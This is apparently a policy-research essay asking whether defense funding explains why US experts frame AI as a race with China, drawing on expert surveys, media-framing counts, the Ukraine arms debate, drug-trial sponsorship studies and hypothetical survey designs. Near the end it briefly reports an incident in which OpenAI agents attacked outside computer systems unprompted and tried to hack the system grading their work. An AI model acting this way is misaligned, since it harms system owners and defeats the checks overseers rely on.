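Saeri and colleagues defined "competitive dynamics" as a race among companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, though the term sounds like the China threat. An expert who rates it highly fears the race itself, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do. Someone like Mahnken, who fears that a rival country will get ahead, would have had trouble expressing that because it isn't among the 24 risks. The survey therefore can't show how many experts rank foreign capability first, whoever funds them.

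The ranking also depends on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked for the three risks that worried each expert most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. They also asked about the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For competitive dynamics, the experts put that chance at about 17 percent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 7 percent if they take sensible, affordable precautions, below the 11 percent for inequality and unemployment. A researcher comparing funders could make the panel look more worried about competitive dynamics or about domestic harms by choosing the question, and so would have to choose it before seeing the answers.

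The survey recorded each expert's type of employer. About 45 percent worked at universities, 5 percent in government and 4 percent at leading AI companies. But an employer's type doesn't reliably show who funds it. A professor at Carnegie Mellon counts as a university expert regardless of how much of the research there the Defense Department funds. The experts listed as co-authors include one from RAND and one from CNAS, both of which have defense and philanthropic donors.

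The groups are also small. Government experts made up five percent of the 272, or about 14 people. If half of them named a risk, the true share among similar government experts could be from about a quarter to three quarters. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each risk.

The survey itself had a sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or the analysis. Two bank employees are co-authors and served on the panel, which judged finance to be one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI. Two people out of 272 could hardly have changed the result, but the sponsorship shows how hard it is to find research on AI risk that nobody with a stake has paid for.

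Other surveys group experts by job. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 safety researchers, academics and industry professionals about which arguments for and against AI safety concerns they found persuasive. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) These groups don't separate experts by funder either, since a safety researcher's salary might come from a foundation, an AI company or DARPA.

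In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence and judged that 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. The researchers controlled for the guests' professions in one analysis but did not examine their funding.

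If funding changes experts' rankings, it may do so through their forecasts, for example of how quickly Chinese AI will improve. Researchers could test for this by eventually comparing those forecasts with what happened. If defense-funded experts consistently expected faster Chinese progress than occurred, and other experts didn't, that would be better evidence of bias than a difference in rankings.

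#### Attitudes to military AI

Two surveys covered people with and without ties to the military, but their questions were about military AI, not about which risks matter most. In 2021 RAND surveyed Silicon Valley technical staff, defense contractor employees and university alumni. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* (Edwards, 2022) reports that the groups' attitudes to military uses of AI were more alike than different. If working for a contractor strongly changed people's opinion of military AI, the contractor employees' answers should have differed more from the other groups'.

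But engineers at an aircraft company aren't policy analysts, and nobody expects them to publish papers that please a donor. The military also paid for this survey. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* lists its funders as the Joint AI Center, which Beall had helped launch, and the Office of Net Assessment, which Hegseth later closed.

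In 2019, CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*. According to a summary by Gupta (2020), most respondents felt positive or neutral about such work, and their willingness to do it varied with their earlier exposure to Pentagon funding. That pattern could arise because the funding changed people's attitudes or because their existing attitudes affected their exposure to it.

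### Counting the language of a race

Race framing is easier to measure than risk rankings because anyone can search for it in print. CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, the trade publication Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. It looked for descriptions of AI as a contest between governments or companies, including phrases such as "arms race," "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent." It then classified each use by whether it was meant to explain the world, urge a change or criticize the idea of a race.

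The number of articles that talked about an AI race grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. That was two years before China published the plan that Transformer treats as the start of American fears of such a race.

Most of the articles used the language of competition to explain events. Among Americans who used it to urge action, the largest numbers came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments were the most prominent.

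This fits the suspicion that the defense establishment promotes the idea of a race, but it is weak evidence of how defense money affects independent experts. A Pentagon official who says America must win is defending his own department's budget, and would have reason to do so without a grant. One of the three outlets, Defense One, focuses on the military, so the sample was bound to include many Pentagon officials. CSET called the findings provisional.

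In *Contending Frames*, a broader follow-up study, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the language of competition with three other ways of presenting AI.

| Way of presenting AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
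| Mass unemployment | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95 percent of articles about AI used none of them, and many of those were ordinary business news. Experts who complain that everyone talks about an AI race may be thinking of the publications that experts read.

AI companies also make up a larger share of the organizations mentioned in the competition articles (36 percent) than US government bodies do (17 percent). PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, carried 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. Some of these uses have nothing to do with China. Imbrie and colleagues searched for AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle," "rivalry" or "competition," so an article about two software firms fighting for customers could count.

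None of the four categories is about misalignment. "Existential risk" was one of the search terms for killer robots, so an article about AI escaping human control would have been counted with articles about autonomous weapons. The counts therefore can't show whether talk of a race displaced talk of misalignment.

#### Governments' own documents

Two studies from 2026 apply similar methods to official documents from the United States, China and the European Union. In one of them, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) reconstructed the story each government tells about AI in its strategy papers. Their results point to an intensifying race between the United States and China, with the EU more of a bystander that hopes to write the rules. They suggest that governments may compete partly for status. If so,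 governments might talk about a race even if no arms company stood to gain.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which words occur near each other in policy texts from 2023 to 2025, to study how governments turn AI into a security issue and what each means by "safety." In the EU's texts, "safety" is closest to "health," and in China's it is closest to "stability." In the American texts it is closest to "robustness" and "reliability," which is consistent with NSCAI and DARPA treating safety as a condition for using AI successfully.

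The American result is fragile, however, because it may rest on one sentence. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through the texts and counted the windows in which two words appeared together. A word used once appears in about 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15, so each seems to occur only once in the American sample.

In the same American texts, the words with the most influential connections include "education," "employment" and "finance," and "privacy" is also central. Guo and Zhang, whose sample includes Biden's executive order on AI, found a government concerned mainly with domestic subjects, while Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues, who read strategy papers, found AI presented as a race. Both sets of findings may be right, because the United States publishes both kinds of document. Anyone who studies think tanks in this way will also have to decide which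 publications to include.

Both studies are about governments, so they don't test whether funding affects experts.

### Evidence from other subjects

#### Arms for Ukraine

Freeman's 2023 study of the debate over arms for Ukraine comes closer to comparing funders, though on a different subject. Freeman checked think tanks' donor lists and counted how often The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal mentioned each think tank in articles about military support for Ukraine. Between March 2022 and January 2023, think tanks with defense money received 1,064 mentions, more than seven times the 147 for those without it.

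That ratio makes the effect look larger than it is, because there were 21 funded think tanks and only six unfunded ones. Funded think tanks averaged about 51 mentions each, and unfunded ones about 25. Human Rights Watch accounts for 118 of the unfunded group's 147 mentions, and it was documenting war crimes and took no position on whether to send weapons. The other five averaged six mentions each. Newspaper readers did hear mostly from funded think tanks, but largely because most of the big foreign-policy ones take some defense money.

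Freeman also read the think tanks' ten most recent publications on the war. He found that those with a lot of defense money often favored sending more weapons, while those with little or none wrote more about Russian politics, diplomacy or the effects of the war. He gives examples but doesn't calculate how strong the link is. He also couldn't compare funded and unfunded institutes among the ten most prominent, since all of them had at least some defense money. He lists the Carnegie Endowment as funded but uses it as a contrast because contractors provide less than one percent of its income.

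Such a pattern is hard to interpret, as the Heritage Foundation's case shows. Heritage had just stopped taking defense money, and Freeman thought its publications showed some of the resulting independence. But Heritage may have given up the money because it had already become more skeptical of military spending. Freeman himself says that his findings show correlation, not causation.

#### Drug trials

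Researchers have measured the effect of funding much better in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely (plausible range 1.19 to 1.51) to reach a conclusion favorable to it. If 50 of every 100 other studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 industry-funded ones would.

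Selection could explain some of this. A company that has already tested a drug in small trials will pay for a large trial only if the drug looks promising, so its large trials should succeed more often even if everyone involved is scrupulous. But the reviewers also found that the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. Choosing promising drugs doesn't explain why researchers wrote conclusions that their data did not support.

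Standard checks of trial quality don't explain the difference either. Industry-funded studies did no worse on most of them and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So funding can be associated with favorable findings even when the methods look sound.

The figure of 1.34 cannot be carried over from medicine to AI policy because the fields differ in two ways. A drug company pays for a study of its own product, while most defense contractors have a less direct stake in how analysts rank AI risks, which should make the effect on AI rankings weaker. But a trial produces data that limit what its authors can claim, and readers can check the claims against the data. Analysts who rank AI risks have much more freedom, and readers have no trial results to check their rankings against. Even in medicine, where the effect is better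 measured, the reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality.

### How hiring or influence could produce the same gap

No one has yet surveyed whether experts' rankings of AI risks differ by funder. Suppose a survey found that 70 percent of analysts at a defense-funded institution ranked foreign capability as the greatest AI risk, compared with 30 percent at other institutions. That result would not show how much of the 40-point gap the funding caused.

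Hiring alone could produce a gap in risk rankings between defense-funded analysts and others, even if no analyst changed their mind. For example, if 200 analysts are looking for work and half rank foreign capability first, a defense-funded institution might hire 70 who do and 30 who don't. If other institutions hire the rest, 70% of analysts at the defense-funded institution would rank foreign capability first, compared with 30% elsewhere, a gap of 40 percentage points.

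Influence alone could also produce this pattern. Suppose instead that at every institution, only 30 percent of analysts rank foreign capability first when they are hired. After a few years of defense money, 40 of the 100 analysts at the funded institution have switched to ranking it first, while analysts elsewhere haven't changed their rankings.

| Share ranking foreign capability first | When hired | Five years later |
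|---|---|---|
| Hiring alone, defense-funded | 70% | 70% |
| Hiring alone, elsewhere | 30% | 30% |
| Influence alone, defense-funded | 30% | 70% |
| Influence alone, elsewhere | 30% | 30% |

A survey taken five years later gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask analysts for their rankings before they start the job, then ask them again every year. They would need to do this at both kinds of institution, because events can change everyone's mind.

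Real data would probably show a mixture of hiring and influence. For example, the share at the defense-funded institution might rise from 50 to 70 percent and the share elsewhere from 20 to 30 percent, perhaps because China has released an impressive model. The 30-point gap when the analysts arrived would be due to hiring. The funded analysts would then have moved 20 points and the others 10, so the estimated influence would be 10 points. With 100 analysts in each group, a 10-point effect would be barely distinguishable from chance, so the study would need many institutions.

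It would also have to track people who leave. Suppose the funded institution hires 70 analysts, evenly split, and 20 of those who don't put foreign capability first later quit because nobody supports their projects. Of the 50 who remain, 35 put it first, which is again 70 percent. Surveying only current staff, before and after the departures, would make this look like influence, although no analyst had changed their ranking.

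Analysts' published opinions might also differ from their private ones. Most of the analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted to censoring themselves, but analysts who do so may still answer an anonymous survey honestly. Researchers should therefore compare each analyst's private ranking of risks with the risks they write about. If defense-funded analysts privately worry about misalignment as much as others do but publish less about it, the funding is affecting what they publish rather than what they believe.

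Even this design leaves it unclear whether funding or knowledge shapes the rankings. Analysts at a defense-funded institution may spend years reading about Chinese weapons and talking to officers who face them. If they come to rank foreign capability higher, it may be because they learned something other analysts don't know. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which the funding changed but the work stayed much the same. Funding and work usually change together, as they did at the Alan Turing Institute.

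### Weighting an expert panel

Governments and researchers often combine experts' judgments into a single ranking, as Saeri and colleagues did. If funded and unfunded experts rank risks differently, that matters even if nobody knows why, because the combined ranking depends on who is on the panel.

Suppose a panel has 30 experts from defense-funded institutions and 10 from elsewhere. If they answer like the analysts in the example, 21 of the 30 and 3 of the 10 rank foreign capability first, which is 24 of 40, or 60 percent. If the organizers instead give the two groups equal weight, the result falls to 50 percent, halfway between the groups' rates of 70 and 30 percent, even though no expert has changed their answer.

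In general, if defense-funded experts carry a share *w* of the total weight, the percentage who put foreign capability first is

70*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 40*w*

Three quarters of the recruited panel work at defense-funded institutions, so *w* is three quarters and the result is 60 percent. If the panel should represent all AI policy experts, and only a fifth of them work at such institutions, *w* should be one fifth and the result is 38 percent.

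The case for reweighting is strongest when the organizers know the makeup of the field and their panel doesn't match it. Pollsters reweight for this reason when too many older people answer the phone. Saeri and colleagues suggest that later studies use reweighted sampling to represent different groups better. But nobody has counted how many AI policy experts have defense funding, and a count would be difficult because some think tanks hide their donors. Equal weights lack this justification because they rest on a judgment that it is fair to give the two groups the same say.

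Reweighting also leaves in the data any opinions that funding has changed. In the hiring example, half of the 200 analysts ranked foreign capability first, and equal weights correctly give 50 percent. In the influence example, equal weights still give 50 percent, although only 30 percent would have ranked it first without the money. An organizer who doesn't know which example is closer to the truth can't tell whether the reweighted figure is right or 20 points too high.

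One argument against any reweighting is that one group may know more about the question. Someone who has spent a career on the Chinese military probably deserves more weight on how China will use AI than on whether models will develop goals of their own. Organizers could ask each expert factual questions, or ask for forecasts that can soon be checked, and give more weight to those who do well. This avoids guessing at a donor's effect.

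Weighting the two groups equally also makes the result less precise when one group is small. Each of the 10 experts from elsewhere then counts three times as much as a defense-funded expert. If one of the 10 changes their mind, the result moves by 5 points, compared with 2.5 points if all experts counted equally. The 40 experts then give an estimate about as precise as an evenly weighted panel of 30. Recruiting 20 more people from elsewhere would be better than giving 10 people triple weight.

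In a Delphi study, organizers would have to address this before the second round. If the 10 experts from elsewhere read that 60 percent of the panel ranks foreign capability first, some may revise their own answers, and weights applied at the end can't undo that. Organizers could show each group's answers separately, or apply the weights to the first round, before anyone has seen the others' answers.

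Finally, the organizer has to decide who counts as defense-funded. The RAND researchers who wrote about verifying AI agreements were funded mostly by philanthropy, but RAND also works for the military. The organizer could put these researchers in either group, and the choice could change the result. The safest course is to fix the groups and weights before collecting answers, and to publish the unweighted figure alongside the weighted one.

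## Other explanations for the race framing

Many people who don't need defense grants also describe AI as a race. According to Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning "global dominance." If the idea spreads this easily without defense money, that money may explain little of its popularity in think tanks.

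There are at least four other explanations for the race framing. It may be correct. AI companies may promote it to win contracts and avoid regulation. Officials may reward people who use it. People may also learn it during careers in national security, regardless of who funds them later. We would expect to see different evidence under each explanation.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
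|---|---|
| The framing is right | Experts on China accept it whoever pays them, and China's government behaves as if it is racing |
| Companies promote it | Companies use it wherever they want something, and change its meaning to suit their business |
| Officials reward it | People use it most when they want something from officials |
| Security careers teach it | People keep it when they change employers |
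| Defense money buys it | Defense-funded experts use it more than similar experts without the money |

### Why the race might be real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that AI could set off an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. A small lead could then become an enormous one and give the leading country a decisive military advantage. If China led, its government might use that advantage to make totalitarian rule permanent. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, explains, Aschenbrenner wanted America to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

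Amodei's 2024 entente strategy has a similar logic. Once the allied democracies were ahead, they would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military.

One premise of this argument has gained support since 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If AI speeds up its own development, being first could matter more than it does with most technologies.

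A more modest case rests on military uses of AI and doesn't depend on AGI. An army can use AI to find targets, break into networks or plan supplies, and its opponents have good reason to care how well it does so. Vice President JD Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that some authoritarian regimes had already used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. Remler's CNAS paper also listed military modernization among the dangers of Chinese AI. This is a sound argument for watching China's military closely and keeping up with it in particular uses of AI, but it doesn't imply that there is a single finish line or that the first country to cross it wins for good.

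Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on how large the lead is. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead, but with a two-month lead they can spend two months at most. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that large leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a gap in test scores can't be converted neatly into months, and two systems can score alike on an easy test while one is much better at hard problems.

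Rendall and his co-authors point to other assumptions, namely that America would reach superintelligence before China started a war to prevent it, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

It is also unclear what leading in AI means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter in a war too. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, it would be odd to assume Americans would still control it.

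### What China's government is trying to do

A race in the full sense requires at least two competitors. According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Chinese planners want to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and cope with an aging population. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

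In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, Chinese officials mention general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what the technology can do for its goals five years ahead. He thinks American policymakers risk working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China. Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the same view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* and argues that American companies are the ones racing.

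What China builds is better evidence of any secret ambitions than its published plans, since a government with a hidden AGI program would hardly announce it in an industrial strategy. Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would probably require. Zhipu AI, a company that does say it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

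Experts disagree, however. CSET's analysts reported in 2025 that China was aggressively pursuing AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build it. The skeptics are also less independent of one another than they appear. Transformer's article draws on a paper that the article's writer and Transformer's editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and his co-authors also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

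By October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors still thought that China did not "appear bent on racing to superintelligence," at least in public. They saw none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the whole future depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to loosen those controls.

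At a summit that September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the two governments, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it. The agreement shows that China's leaders were willing to talk, but not what they want from AI, since a country trying to catch up would also like its rival to slow down and negotiate. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

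Chinese readers encounter Western warnings about AI. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with two leading Chinese academics. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a prominent Chinese commentary that stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Such coverage suggests that concern about catastrophe has an audience in China, though it does not amount to policy.

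The race could still become real if Chinese leaders conclude that America is racing and decide to do the same. A Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in 2025 complained that the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which announces a race for global dominance, made life hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

China is a capable military rival that uses AI, which is enough to explain why many security experts write about competition with it. The further claim that both governments are racing to AGI has much less support, so something besides the evidence must help explain why it is so common in Washington.

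### What AI companies gain from it

AI companies have a financial motive to frame AI as a race. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sought billions of dollars in government funding for the company. He told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI had to compete with it. One official later concluded that this claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

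Other technology companies used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." The AI Now Institute documents this argument in several policy debates. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the security dangers of four antitrust bills. A year later, an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce said that a federal privacy law could hurt the country in its "global race with China." The lobbyists seldom mentioned that China's government was tightening its own antitrust enforcement and data protection rules at the time.

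AI Now adds that soon after the lobby group's paper appeared, former senior defense officials signed a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve signers had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies, so a reader who checked only for defense money would have missed the relevant interest.

By 2025 the argument had become routine. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data, even though copyright has very little to do with national defense. Google's submission was milder and referred to a "global AI competition."

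Companies and investors also took the argument to voters. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned on a website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Andreessen's venture capital firm paid for the site. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." In 2026 the advocacy group Build American AI also campaigned through social-media influencers.

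Abiri argues that a race justifies deregulation only if three further claims are true: any lead gained from deregulation will last, regulation really slows companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three. His argument is weaker on whether regulation slows companies than on whether a lead would last, because much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and findings about cars and power plants may not apply to AI.

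Companies also disagree about how to win the race, and each one's answer suits its business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers of AI models, says democracies must keep their lead in computing power. Anthropic has at least accepted some cost for its position, since in September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based.

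#### Palantir on both sides

Palantir and Scale AI argued for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal with the department in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The military might have bought the software anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the argument led to the contracts.

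Defense funding is hard to separate from industry lobbying in Palantir's case. Palantir is a defense contractor, so its sponsorship of the Atlantic Council's commission counts as national-security funding, but it also sells AI and lobbies for policies that favor the AI industry. The payment therefore supports both explanations, and anyone who adds up the money behind each will count it twice. This problem hardly arises with Lockheed Martin or a shipbuilder, but it is growing because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also taken Pentagon contracts.

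### What officials reward

Samm Sacks, a China expert at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The sponsors of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a safety bill, seem to have chosen its name for this reason. An analyst who wants a meeting, an invitation to testify or a government job has the same incentive to mention China, with or without a defense donor.

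Officials and their allies can also discourage people from voicing the opposite message. After Sanders's panel, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials," and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Appeals to foreign competition don't always succeed, though. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the measure, but it did not become law. In 2021 President Biden's order on competition rejected the idea that America needs domestic monopolies to compete with foreign ones. The intelligence official who heard Altman's pitch wasn't persuaded either.

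This explanation is also hard to isolate, because many of the officials came from the companies. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, who wrote for the Palantir foundation's journal, became an under secretary of state. When Helberg talks about a race with China, he could be speaking as an official, as a Palantir adviser or as someone who believes it.

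Many analysts did not change their advice when the Trump administration began easing the chip controls, which suggests they weren't only telling officials what they wanted to hear. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's national-security experts at the decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. These experts attacked the administration for helping China, even though it had put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan.

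### What security careers teach

Their persistence fits better with the idea that people learn the race framing during their careers. Tarun Chhabra has held the same view in three jobs. He worked at CSET with funding from a safety foundation, then advised Biden on technology while the White House prepared the chip controls. In December 2025 he appeared before the Senate for Anthropic. There Chhabra (2025) said access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. He also said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

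None of these three employers is a defense contractor in the usual sense, although Anthropic sells to the Pentagon. Chhabra's career is still only one case, and Anthropic presumably hired him partly because he already agreed with Amodei about chips.

A security career gives people reasons to see AI as a race. An officer or intelligence analyst learns to ask what an adversary could do, and gets more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, whose work Abiri cites, argued that people are also prone to "hawkish biases" that lead them to favor competitive strategies. The habit of planning against an adversary seems to better explain why the framing is more common in some professions than others, since hawkish biases presumably affect civil-rights lawyers as well as generals.

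Zero-sum thinking about AI is particularly common among American policymakers and think tanks, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. We can't tell from this whether training or funding is the cause, because the same people usually have both. Comparing them with security experts whose country has less at stake would help.

In July 2026 the Austrian Institute for International Affairs published *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One* (Späth 2026) under a cooperation agreement with Austria's defense ministry. The ministry thus supported a paper whose subtitle rejects the race framing. Austria is a neutral country without a leading AI company, and its ministry gains nothing if Americans believe in a race. This small example suggests that a defense funder's interests matter more than its connection to defense.

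RAND, which relies largely on government funding, has also published arguments on both sides. The volume it produced with Perry World House includes an essay by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warning that unbridled competition "invites disaster." In another essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rival states more stable. RAND paid for the project with philanthropic gifts and its own operating income, so the Pentagon did not commission it.

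The career explanation still leaves room for the influence of defense money. The Pentagon pays for much of the education and early work of people who later become security experts, through military service, research grants and contracts. An analyst at an institute with no defense donors may still think in ways shaped by training the Pentagon funded twenty years earlier. A donor list would not show this influence, and ending current donations would not undo it.

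### When company leaders asked to slow down

In September 2026 the industry's message changed. Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted the democracies to build AI quickly, called for a slower pace. His first reason was the speed of progress now that AI helps to build AI. His second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei thought that a more capable but equally misaligned group could cause catastrophic damage.

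He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI development should go, but he kept the part of the race framing in which the United States must stay ahead of a rival. He said that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and he still supports export controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares the company's confidence about China to religious dogma.

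Commercial interest may explain part of the change. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the least to lose if everyone slows down. That would not explain why Altman, whose company was behind, liked the idea of slowing down. The heads of both companies may simply have been alarmed by what their own systems were doing.

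Washington's framing changed much less. Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins," and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of the month. Within days of the accord, and a week after the summit with Xi, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

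This is some evidence against the idea that AI companies control the framing. If officials had only been repeating what the companies told them, they should have softened when some of the most prominent company leaders did. But the industry was not united. In August Zuckerberg was still calling for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," and the super PACs had already been funded. A few weeks is also little time for a government to change a position it has held for years.

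Amodei's change shows that new evidence can lead someone to rank misalignment higher among AI's dangers, without any known change in defense funding. It is weaker evidence about think-tank analysts, who don't run AI companies and see less of what the models do. No one can yet confirm that defense funding held steady, because Quincy's latest yearly figures for contractors are from 2024.

The autumn of 2026 nevertheless provides a useful test, because every analyst in Washington heard about the same incident at about the same time. A researcher could compare what defense-funded and other analysts wrote about misalignment in the year before and the year after. If attention to misalignment rose by a similar amount in both groups, the funding isn't keeping anyone from responding to evidence. If it hardly rose among the defense-funded analysts, either their funding or their training could be the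 reason.

### What is left for defense money to explain

Defense money isn't needed to explain where the race framing came from or why it spread. Technology companies were using it against regulation by 2018, and they applied it to copyright and privacy, in which missile makers have no stake. Defense money is also a poor explanation for the experts' anger over Nvidia's sales to China. Lockheed Martin doesn't obviously gain or lose when a Chinese company buys an H20 chip, and someone with a career in export controls would object to the sale without being paid to.

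Funding explains more where contractors have something to sell. The claim that the armed forces must adopt AI faster is narrower than the race framing, and contractors funded some of the most prominent work promoting it, including the Booz Allen report with CSIS and the Atlantic Council's first commission. The companies probably didn't create the authors' opinions, but they paid for staff, events and publications that supported faster military purchasing.

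Funding may also help explain why some advice is scarce. Someone can believe that America is in a race and still think the Pentagon should test AI for two years before using it in combat, or never use it in some weapons. Companies that sell military AI and a Pentagon that wants to adopt it quickly have little reason to fund work that argues for such limits.

A researcher could measure this remaining effect by comparing former officers and defense officials who had similar careers but now work at different institutes, some that take contractors' money and some that refuse it. The researcher could ask them how long the military should test an AI system before buying it and which uses it should rule out. If both groups gave similar answers, the money would explain little beyond what careers already do. If those at the contractor-funded institutes wanted shorter tests and fewer limits, the difference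 would be the most that current funding could explain, because some of it would come from whom the institutes chose to hire.
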